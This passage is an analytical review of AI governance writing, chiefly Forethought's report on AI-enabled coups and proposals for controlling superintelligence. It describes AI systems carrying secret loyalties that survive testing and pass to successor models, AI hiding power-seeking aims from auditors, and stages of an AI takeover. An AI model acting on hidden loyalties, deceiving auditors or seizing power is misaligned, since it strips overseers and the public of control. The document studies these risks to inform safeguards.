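Even thinking can be worth doing early if it changes how people use AI later. Officials may not trust AI advice, or procurement rules may stop them from using it. An AI adviser that flatters a president would lead to different decisions from one that challenges him. If only a few company leaders had access to advice from superintelligent AI, others would struggle to hold them to account.

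### The proposed preparations

MacAskill and Moorhouse favour preparations that would help with many challenges, including unforeseen ones. They want developers to build AI tools that check arguments, make forecasts and advise governments. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also want civil servants to have access to the best models, because British and American officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use public AI systems.

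Developers should also decide in advance what their AI will do in rare, high-stakes situations. For instance, if an AI is told to obey both the American constitution and the president, developers need to specify how confident it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Clear rules would make abuses of power harder. They would also help with treaties if other countries could verify that the AI follows them.

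MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep advanced AI available to many people. They suggest that AI researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Researchers would have to do this soon, because they lose their leverage once AI can do their jobs.

Governments could also agree in advance on an event that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. That would keep them from getting used to each small step and never reacting. But the proposed event would be hard to verify. Even company staff have trouble judging how much AI speeds up their own work, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could report a figure just below half.

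The ideas for slowing the explosion are the most debatable. One is for the United States and its allies to build a lead large enough to let them pause when necessary, but this would create the kind of advantage that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. The two propose that the leading countries promise to share power and benefits, so the plan depends on credible commitments, which they describe as very challenging.

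*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests starting the explosion earlier to limit how much it can accelerate. If people make some of the possible software improvements now, fewer will be left when AI takes over the research. This might lower the peak speed, but it would leave less time for treaties, training and elections, which looks like a bad trade for a government that has barely begun to prepare.

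### The case that change will be slow

A month later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a very different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers can invent an AI method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

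Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that developers miss. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to predict sepsis from the treatment for it.

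Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their argument points to a weakness in the century-in-a-decade calculation, which measures technology by economic productivity. Productivity rises only when people use inventions, and the model has no separate term for how long that takes. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years. If the lag were closer to 40 years, most of the new inventions would still be unused when the decade ended.

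But many of the grand challenges don't require wide use of AI. A government can deploy drones without waiting for companies to reorganise, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also accept that a very powerful company could do catastrophic damage, and call such concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents. Their case is stronger on jobs and economic growth than on the risks that most worry MacAskill and Moorhouse.

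Narayanan and Kapoor agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that institutions change slowly, but the two pairs draw opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness limits how much damage AI can do in any one year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is what makes fast technology dangerous. Each pair can be right about different technologies. For example, a hospital's caution protects patients from bad software, but it doesn't protect anyone from an enemy's drones.

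Scott Alexander of *AI 2027* objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed whether AI could improve itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they answered that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation or the need to learn from real-world use. They also said the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if the field achieved it.

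They complained that people confuse making AI available with getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. But barriers to use can fall quickly. When GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without anybody having to learn anything.

The disagreement is also partly about pace. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan seems to expect a gradual path to AGI, or something very like it, over the next few decades, and objects that "normal" is the wrong word for that. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens wrote that the essay *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show whether the essay is right.

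Evidence from 2026 favours MacAskill and Moorhouse on the speed of research. They expected mathematics to be one of the fields that accelerated most, and its rapid progress was a major reason Patel shortened his forecast. METR's November estimate for Anthropic also makes it much harder to argue that self-improvement is far off.

The evidence on diffusion is mixed. Claude Code's revenue shows that a whole profession can take up an AI tool within months. But programmers can easily test an AI's work and don't need a regulator's approval to use it, so Narayanan and Kapoor would expect programming to change early.

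Past technologies don't settle the question either. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) considers electrification a good comparison but would give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technologies, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. These episodes suggest that a burst of invention is a poor guide to when productivity will rise, or for how long.

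In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who assume AGI will magically dissolve human institutions. This is fair to some predictions, but not to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who worry because they expect slow institutions to survive.

The two sides agree more on policy than on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, preparing to limit harm when it occurs instead of trying to predict and prevent all of it. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, all of which would also help in an intelligence explosion. They disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about a protected lead, because restricting powerful AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure. If one company's model has a flaw, everything built on that model shares it.

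Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these proposals cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. And if AI made years of progress in months, a government would have only weeks to notice and change its laws.

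## The April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups

MacAskill and Moorhouse had warned that people might use AI to take over a country well before superintelligence arrived. A month later, Forethought published a detailed study of that danger, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). The paper examines how one person or a small group could seize power illegitimately by relying on AI instead of human supporters, including in established democracies, where coups have been very rare. It also considers what companies and governments could do to prevent this. Its main argument is that plotters have always needed many other people to go along with them, and that AI could remove this need.

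### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, officers take over the government by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes all the checks on their power. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez won office, and became an authoritarian state over the next two decades. Military coups used to be common. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a Lawfare review reports that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and half of those in Asia had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000.

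Most of the soldiers who decide whether a coup succeeds are not part of the plot. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts. He described a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to end up on the winning side, which is the side most officers expect to win. He rejected the idea that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one.

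For example, suppose an officer loses 10 points for ending up on the losing side and 2 points for supporting a coup the officer dislikes. If the coup succeeds with probability p, the officer loses 10p points on average by opposing it and 10(1 − p) + 2 by supporting it. Supporting it loses fewer points when p is above 0.6. An army whose officers all dislike a coup will therefore support it if they all think it has a better than 60% chance of success.

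In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Davidson explained that a plotter with a tenth of the army can win by occupying important buildings, announcing that the generals support the coup, and relying on everyone else's silence to make the claim believable. Plotters rush to capture radio stations so they can make this announcement. The other soldiers might all prefer the old government, but finding out whether their colleagues agree is dangerous.

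Even after a successful coup, the plotter still needs other people's cooperation. Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because of widespread discontent.

Rulers have tried to protect themselves from coups by counterbalancing, the political science term for dividing their forces, such as by setting up a presidential guard or militarised police outside the army's command. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, Erica De Bruin, who wrote a 2020 book on the subject, said counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, but can also anger the army into attempting one and makes civil war more likely. Her earlier research, summarised in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état*, found that it works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and less by making it harder for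 plotters to coordinate.

The evidence on such defences is mixed. *Coup-proofing*, a study of how to measure them, cites research that found no link between the number of separate ground forces and either coup attempts or their success, although paramilitary forces seemed to reduce both.

The United States also relies on its soldiers' attitudes. De Bruin said in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that the American military has internalised a norm against interfering directly in politics. But such a norm exists only in people, so it would not automatically survive if machines replaced soldiers.

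### The three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues assumed AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power, and it could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. They pointed out that many researchers and company leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years, but did not predict a date themselves.

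"AI-Enabled Coups" estimates that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 for about 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If an AI needed as many calculations a second as the brain, the company could run 1 million to 10 billion copies of the AI at once. Each copy could work almost five times as many hours a year as an American employee, so they would equal 5 million to 50 billion workers. For comparison, about 20 million people worldwide work in research and development.

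At the low end of this range, one company would have the equivalent of a quarter of the world's researchers, which is not obviously enough to overpower a state. Davidson and colleagues think the high end is more plausible. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company leader who secretly diverted 1% of the company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million very capable people working on how to seize power.

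The first of the report's three risk factors is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce or military is designed to openly obey one leader above law or institution. Human subordinates can refuse a leader's orders, but a singularly loyal AI workforce would not. In 1973, for example, the American attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official carried out the order, but the public had seen the other two refuse.

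Leaders could give respectable reasons for demanding this loyalty. A president could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones always have, and that a rival country won't wait while lawyers debate the details. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text prohibits it.

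A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. Like a spy, the system would do its official job well while looking for chances to help someone else. Davidson thought the AI of 2025 was not capable enough to hide a loyalty under extensive testing. Later systems might be, and if AI replaced most of a company's researchers, few people would be left to notice the loyalty. AI systems would also be building their own successors, so a loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached systems used by governments and armies. Detection methods will improve too, but outside auditors might have to use weaker AI than the company they audit.

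The third risk factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most dangerous capabilities. The rising cost of training AI, a government decision to merge AI companies, or a feedback loop in AI research could leave one AI project far ahead of the rest. Within that project, a few executives or officials might then keep the best systems to themselves, citing security.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that exclusive access became a more immediate concern with Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The post's main concern is that someone could hack autonomous military systems, though this would require a military that already depends on them.

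Each risk factor makes the others worse. A head of government with exclusive access could get better advice on how to push singularly loyal AI through a reluctant legislature. A company leader whose AI researchers obeyed every order could have them create secret loyalties without any employee finding out. A plotter wouldn't need to control every machine, because a small loyal force might be enough if the rest of the army did nothing.

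Some routes to a coup don't require robots. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a president investigate every opponent for minor offences, or monitor far more people than any police force can. AI could also cause unemployment and bitter political disputes, and Davidson and colleagues cite research linking such upheaval to coups. They also share Drago and Laine's worry that revenue from AI could make governments less accountable.

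Dafoe had already raised the idea that machines could free a ruler from human helpers in 2018, as had Bostrom and colleagues. Other writers, such as Xiao Qiang in a 2019 article on digital surveillance in China, had studied how technology helps existing autocrats. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had asked how long a regime with AGI could last.

Davidson and colleagues concentrated on how someone would get such power, including in a democracy. They treated the leaders of AI companies as possible plotters and showed how a plot could begin with the automation of AI research, long before any army used the results. Unlike the 2018 papers, the report listed safeguards specific enough for a company or government to start work on.

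### Company leaders, heads of government and military officials

Company leaders would have the best access to AI, because they control how their company trains its models and can use a new model months before anyone else. But they have no lawful claim to an army's obedience, so they would probably have to keep secret any loyalty they built into an AI. They could never be sure that a new test wouldn't expose it years later.

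Military equipment would be another obstacle to a coup. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems built for different machines, and its contractors and security staff would be checking them for foreign sabotage. Davidson told AXRP that controlling them all through one company's AI might be too hard.

Coups by companies have little precedent. American fruit companies were involved in coups in poor countries, but Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. He thought this was partly because soldiers operate the weapons and armies buy from several manufacturers, so those manufacturers would have to conspire. If a single company's AI both designed and operated a country's weapons, neither protection would remain.

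Heads of government have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They already have authority over officials and troops, so they can openly demand loyal AI and call it legitimate, without relying on a technical trick that might fail. But legislators, judges and voters can see what they are doing and try to stop it. Heads of government also don't usually control the most capable AI, so they would have to buy it, take it over or bring its development into the government.

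Military officials command the forces that a coup needs, and some would have clearance for AI tools that few civilians could use. But until robots replace most soldiers, officials attempting a coup must still persuade everyone else that they have already won, which is the problem Singh described. If most officers came to rely on the same AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could help a coup succeed by making it look inevitable. Otherwise, officers planning a coup depend on AI that other people build and on colleagues who mostly believe in obeying the constitution.

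Heads of government seem the most worrying of the three in the near term, because they would need the least new technology. Davidson thought openly loyal military AI could be enough, without a brilliant AI strategist. Company leaders become a bigger threat if AI research accelerates enough to put one company far ahead.

Some plotters might believe they were preventing something worse. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post introducing the report, one reader imagined leaders responding to the risk by installing their allies at AI companies and racing harder against China. Another replied that this amounts to staging a coup before someone else does. A third argued that any given person is very unlikely to win such a contest, so everyone would do better to join forces and make coups impossible.

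That is good advice for most people, but it is less likely to persuade someone who is already president or runs the leading AI company. A practical test of a safeguard is whether a leader would still support it if a rival were about to take office. Requiring both parties to approve any change to the rules for military AI passes this test, but putting a loyal friend in charge of an AI company does not.

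### The parallel with AI takeover

An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power to pursue their own aims, would happen in much the same way as an AI-enabled coup.

| Stage | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI surpasses people at the skills needed to seize power | The same |
| Aims | The AI has power-seeking aims that nobody intended | The AI serves a small group |
| Detection | The AI hides its aims during testing | The group demands obedience openly, or the AI hides whom it serves |
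| Spread | Companies, governments and armies come to rely on the AI | The same |
| Seizure | The AI takes power for itself | The AI takes power for the group |

An AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup differ mainly in how the AI gets the wrong aims. In a takeover, the aims are an accident of training, and the AI has to work out for itself how to hide them. In a coup, people with a large research budget could work deliberately on instilling and hiding them. Davidson therefore expects sophisticated secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can scheme successfully on their own.

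Solving alignment would not prevent a coup, because AI that reliably does what its developer wants is what a plotter needs. A coup might still happen if alignment were unsolved, since the plotter could wrongly believe the AI was obedient.

Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups were perhaps the second most important risk from AI, after AI takeover. He thought extra effort would do more good on coups than on takeover, because so few people were working on coups. He guessed that AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup in the United States each had about a 10% chance of happening, but called the figure "very made up".

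He ranked coups above terrorism using AI-designed diseases, partly because many people want more power and very few want to kill everyone. The regime a coup installed could also last, since its AI officials and soldiers would never change sides. A coup in the country with the best AI could also give its leader a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world.

One objection is that an AI able to seize a country might not hand control to the person it was working for. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, hoped this risk would deter company leaders from attempting a coup. He reasoned that a leader who had just seen an AI deceive every outside auditor should wonder whether it was also deceiving the company. Even a leader who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would be accepting a 5% chance of disaster for everyone, despite already having a comfortable life.

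Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have much better tests than outsiders and might already have decided that the AI was safe enough to sell. Filan replied that a plotter would have to push the AI into the military faster than a cautious company otherwise would, and Davidson agreed that this offered some hope. The objection shows that a careful plotter has a reason to hesitate, but a reckless one might still stage a coup and then lose power to the AI.

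A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup might be the better outcome if it ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely, and if rule by a small group were only a tenth as bad as rule by AI. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a coup would destroy a tenth of it. If the risk of AI takeover is 20% without a coup, the expected loss is 20%. A coup that eliminated this risk would reduce the expected loss to 10%.

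But in these circumstances, the coup helps only if it cuts the risk of AI takeover from 20% to below about 11%. If it cut the risk only to 12%, the expected loss would be 12% plus a tenth of the remaining 88%, or almost 21%, which is worse than the 20% expected without a coup.

It could well fail to do that. One reply in the discussion pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI with little human supervision, because most people would oppose them, which would make it easy for misaligned AI to take power. If the AI did hand power back, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover had never been very likely. Another reply added that the race between countries would continue, and that a world too careless to prevent coups would probably have neglected alignment too.

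### Rules for AI and the limits of law

Davidson and colleagues first propose rules about what AI may do. They want developers to put these rules in model specs, the documents that describe how an AI should behave and that developers train it to follow. The rules should require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone create a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. Contracts between AI companies and governments should contain similar conditions, and government AI should not serve the interests of a party.

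Davidson and colleagues argue that military AI needs stricter rules. They suggest dividing autonomous weapons among many lower-ranking officers, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, orders to a large force could require approval from several officials, with more approvals for bigger changes in its objectives. They also consider a complete ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

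Such rules could weaken a lawful government. Waiting for five signatures during a missile attack could be disastrous, and AI that refused orders whenever the law was unclear might fail in an emergency. Requiring more approvals as the stakes rise partly solves the problem of delay, since a commander could still respond to an attack without being able to redirect the whole army.

Deciding what AI should do is harder when the law itself is in dispute. Davidson and colleagues reject training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, because those people could have hidden intentions. If AI deferred to a court or committee, its members could stage a coup by ruling in their own favour. If AI interpreted the rules itself, someone could exploit a loophole. The AI could instead predict what judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, though this is hard to define. Davidson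 and colleagues recommend testing AI on enormous numbers of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on it.

AI could also follow the law too faithfully. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson agreed that obeying the letter of the law might lock in too much. If California declared independence illegally but with wide public support, an automated army would have to back one side or stay out, and its developers would in effect have made that decision years earlier. This is a good reason for a legislature to debate these rules in public, because a company's staff have no authority to settle such questions.

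### Enforcement, openness and shared access

A written rule won't stop a coup if the AI ignores it or an executive can disable it. Companies already train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them, but requests that help a coup can look innocent. Lobbying is legal, for example, and people have to find security flaws to fix them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to keep records of how staff use powerful AI and compare them with each person's official duties.

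The report also recommends that companies carry out alignment audits, which are investigations into whether a model has hidden objectives. Auditors would need access to the model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. Different teams should control different stages of development, and security should protect models even from the company's most senior executives. Finally, a team should try to get around all these protections under realistic conditions.

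Some companies train versions of their models without safeguards, for research. A commenter asked why they need to. A co-author of the report replied that companies could plausibly do without such models, and could adapt a model for a particular test and delete it afterwards.

Outsiders can act only if they know what is happening, so Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose what their AI can do, who is using it and with how much computing power, including for models they have not released. They say details too dangerous to publish should still be shared with many employees, officials from different branches of government, representatives of every major party and independent auditors. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers.

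Sharing access to AI is harder because wider access also helps terrorists and hostile states. Davidson and colleagues recommend different arrangements for different capabilities.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political and strategic advice | The public where possible, otherwise many trusted groups, including all political parties |
| Hacking and computer security | First the people who protect critical systems, under supervision, then others |
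| AI research | Employees in several teams, auditors and government evaluators |
| Weapons development | Few people, overseen by several government bodies |

The April 2025 report warns most strongly against giving a single person or group exclusive access to an AI capability. Giving nobody access is safe only if nobody can get around the restriction, since anyone who did would have the capability to themselves. Even with equal access to a model, a group with far more computing power could get much more work out of it.

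Governments should also buy military AI from several suppliers. Davidson suggested that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. If each supplier independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were compromised would be 1%. But independence is hard to achieve. If two suppliers use the same AI company's models to design their weapons, that company could corrupt both.

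The second supplier also creates a new danger, because either supplier could stop the robot from working. In the same example, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them is compromised. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of the military's AI systems if the other 90% responded to a crisis by doing nothing, so teaching AI to refuse illegal orders might not be enough to stop a coup. De Bruin's research suggests that the forces outside the plot need a reason to resist. A plan for military AI should therefore also settle who may order the AI to defend the government, and on whose authority.

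### Safeguards for a single national project

A leader determined to seize power would try to remove these protections, but Davidson and colleagues argue that some are hard for one person to remove, such as contract terms that can't be changed without a company's agreement. They also expect many would-be plotters to be opportunists who wouldn't try if seizing power looked difficult. As long as nobody knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, even powerful people have reason to prevent one.

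This last argument depends on early action. *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy, and leader survival* (2017) found that political leaders do less to protect themselves against their armies as the risk of a coup rises, because the army can threaten to stage one in response. AI companies or presidents with enough power could deter legislators from restraining them in the same way.

The hardest decision about safeguards is whether a country should merge its leading AI companies into one project. Davidson and colleagues advise against a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. No outside developer would have AI good enough to check the project's models for secret loyalties. The project would also have no competitors to push it into selling its best systems, and it would be the kind of single point of failure that worried Narayanan and Kapoor.

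On the other hand, a single project could end the race between companies, spend more on safety and protect its models better from theft, all of which might reduce the risk of AI takeover. People who worry about AI takeover may therefore reasonably support a merger that people who worry about coups oppose. Most other safeguards, such as audits and security, reduce both risks.

If a government does create such a project, Davidson and colleagues want the legislature, the courts and preferably allied countries to oversee it. They also want several organisations to be able to sell access to its AI, and no official to be able to make major decisions alone. They cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as an example of countries sharing decisions. In it, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent.

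Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed national project could make a coup less likely than it was in 2025, because so little constrained AI companies or presidents at the time. He thought several well-regulated companies would probably be even safer. But a government is most likely to create a national project during a confrontation with a rival, when a president can most easily argue that outside oversight would take too long.

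## Plans for who should build and control superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

Between March 2025 and July 2026, researchers published several plans for settling in advance who controls superintelligence. Otherwise, a president might settle it by creating a national project during a confrontation, before anyone had compared the alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, relies on rival states threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to companies in which people worldwide can buy shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project run by a coalition of democracies. *An International Agreement to Prevent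 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty to halt development. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wants to slow development and sets out how in a new scenario, *AI 2040*, which it also calls Plan A.

| Plan | Who builds it | Who can stop it | How others check | Who shares power and gains |
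|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Rival states and companies, short of a bid for dominance | Any rival able to sabotage it | Spying, and some openness about data centres | Rival states keep each other in check, and each divides its own gains |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | The host government | The host's regulators and company oversight | Shareholders worldwide, and governments through taxes |
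| International project | Companies working for a coalition of democracies | Any founding government, with a kill switch | Shared control of data centres and models | Members according to investment, with 10% of shares for cooperating countries |
| Halt by treaty | Nobody, until it is safe | A council led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections and limits on research | Everyone keeps existing AI, and the rest waits |
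| Plan A | Companies in many countries, under a common ceiling | The United States or China, at the cost of their own computing power | Chip tracking, audited data centres and published research | Everyone, through access to AI and a dividend |

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state could secretly sabotage the rival's project, attack its computers openly or, in the end, bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make a bid for superintelligence. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what goes on inside.

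MAIM is attractive because it requires very little trust. States already have spies, hackers and a motive to stop a rival from dominating them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the proposal but accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

It objects that MAIM works only as long as projects are easy to sabotage. If developers protect their data centres well enough against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat is a missile attack, which would be dangerously destabilising between nuclear powers. Developers also have good reason to want this protection, because it stops terrorists and hostile states from stealing their models.

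MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance points out that states would also have to recognise a dangerous project in time. Nuclear powers have radar that can detect incoming missiles. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a similar threat in Plan A, compares the situation with AI to relying on a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing.

Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency flags 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. About two thirds of the projects it flagged would be harmless. A government that waited for better evidence might act too late, especially if the rival was improving its software on chips it already had.

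MIRI adds that a country could build very capable AI for economic reasons, with no plan to dominate anyone, and still lose control of it. Rivals might not consider such a project worth a war until it was too late.

### Companies open to investors everywhere

Bostrom wanted a plan that could work soon, with institutions that already exist. Under his proposal, open global investment, one or more AI companies would sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. In a preamble to the paper, he called the proposal "basically the status quo" and said he was not proposing it with a very high level of conviction.

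The host government, probably the United States, could still block unsafe products or shut down development until a company met its safety standards. In return for investors' money and cooperation, it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special taxes on them or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promise.

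Bostrom thinks property rights may be more durable than any institution created for AGI. Powerful people in many countries would lose money if a government seized the companies, so they would have a reason to defend the arrangement. Rival countries would also have a little less reason to race if they had a share of the profits and some votes. But Bostrom concedes that China might well continue its own projects, because the United States could refuse to sell it the best AI.

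He also argues that his plan is fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, while it would be 0.96 for a project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any.

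This comparison leaves out how much the very rich would own. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably an even larger fraction of its shares. In the American project with equal stakes, no 1% of the world's population could hold more than about 24%. Open investment would include more countries, but a truly democratic national project would give less power to the people at the top.

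Bostrom doubts that a national project would stay democratic. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Even Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Votes could be even more concentrated than shares. Bostrom's example includes shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and all the others had one, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes. He would like voting power to be widely distributed too, but the plan doesn't require it.

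Bostrom admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a rapid intelligence explosion. He suggests that company leaders meet regularly with a government task force, or that officials work inside the company. Much would still depend on the judgement of a few people, which is what worries Davidson and colleagues.

### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. By default, the project's governing board would decide which rules the AI follows and what it does when they are unclear. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the board might command AI that could run nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other country. Nobody could then force the board to give power back, though it could choose to.

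A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government has much more force and can take it over. Forethought still thinks a government should lead from the start, because company boards were not designed to exercise political power and a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board. If the government is going to intervene anyway, it would do better to plan the project with allies than to seize a company in a hurry.

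The argument depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and mostly confined to one project. If progress ran into a shortage of chips or competitors soon caught up, the first project would have a very valuable product but could not rule anyone. Forethought describes its recommendations as weakly held and says they leave out many considerations. The author does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

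Forethought's preferred design follows Intelsat, an international organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, so that China could join more easily later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI.

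The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree. It could also block any major decision, since everyone else together would have only 48% of the votes.

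To stop the United States from taking over, Forethought proposes putting half of the data centres in other countries and giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches. Each founding country would keep part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two thirds of them agreed.

These protections would be strongest before the project succeeded. The AI has to run to be useful, so a usable copy would probably end up in an American data centre. By then, it might also be good enough at hacking to help someone disable the kill switches. The founders would need to install and test their protections long before the project reached AGI.

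The coalition would have a large advantage in money, talent and chips. Forethought suggests using it for training runs 3 to 10 times as large as they would otherwise be, so that the project could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion. The larger runs would make AGI arrive sooner. The author would gladly accept this in exchange for more control over development, but the trade-off makes sense only if the project's leaders actually pause.

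Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the equity and a promise to respect their sovereignty, provided they stopped training frontier models. The offer is partly meant to keep them from stealing the model or bombing a data centre. Votes would be fixed in advance, because a country that could rapidly create digital citizens could otherwise outvote everyone else.

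Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project open to all countries on equal terms. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold improvement, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is only about a tenfold improvement. This reasonably measures protection against dictatorship, but is much less convincing as a measure of fairness. The coalition would leave out most of humanity, and the governments of those left out would have to trust promises from a project that might soon be strong enough to break them.

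### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compared one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in December 2024. A single project could stop for three months to fix a problem with its AI without a domestic competitor overtaking it, and it would have fewer buildings and employees to protect against spies.

Having fewer projects also means fewer chances for a fatal mistake. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. The real difference between five projects and one would be smaller, because companies use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes. But competition could raise each project's risk, as it does in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

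The best argument for having several projects is that no single group can decide everything. A company that builds a secret loyalty into its AI risks a rival discovering it. Customers and governments can go elsewhere if one company abuses its position, and competition gives companies a reason to sell their best AI rather than keep it for themselves. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

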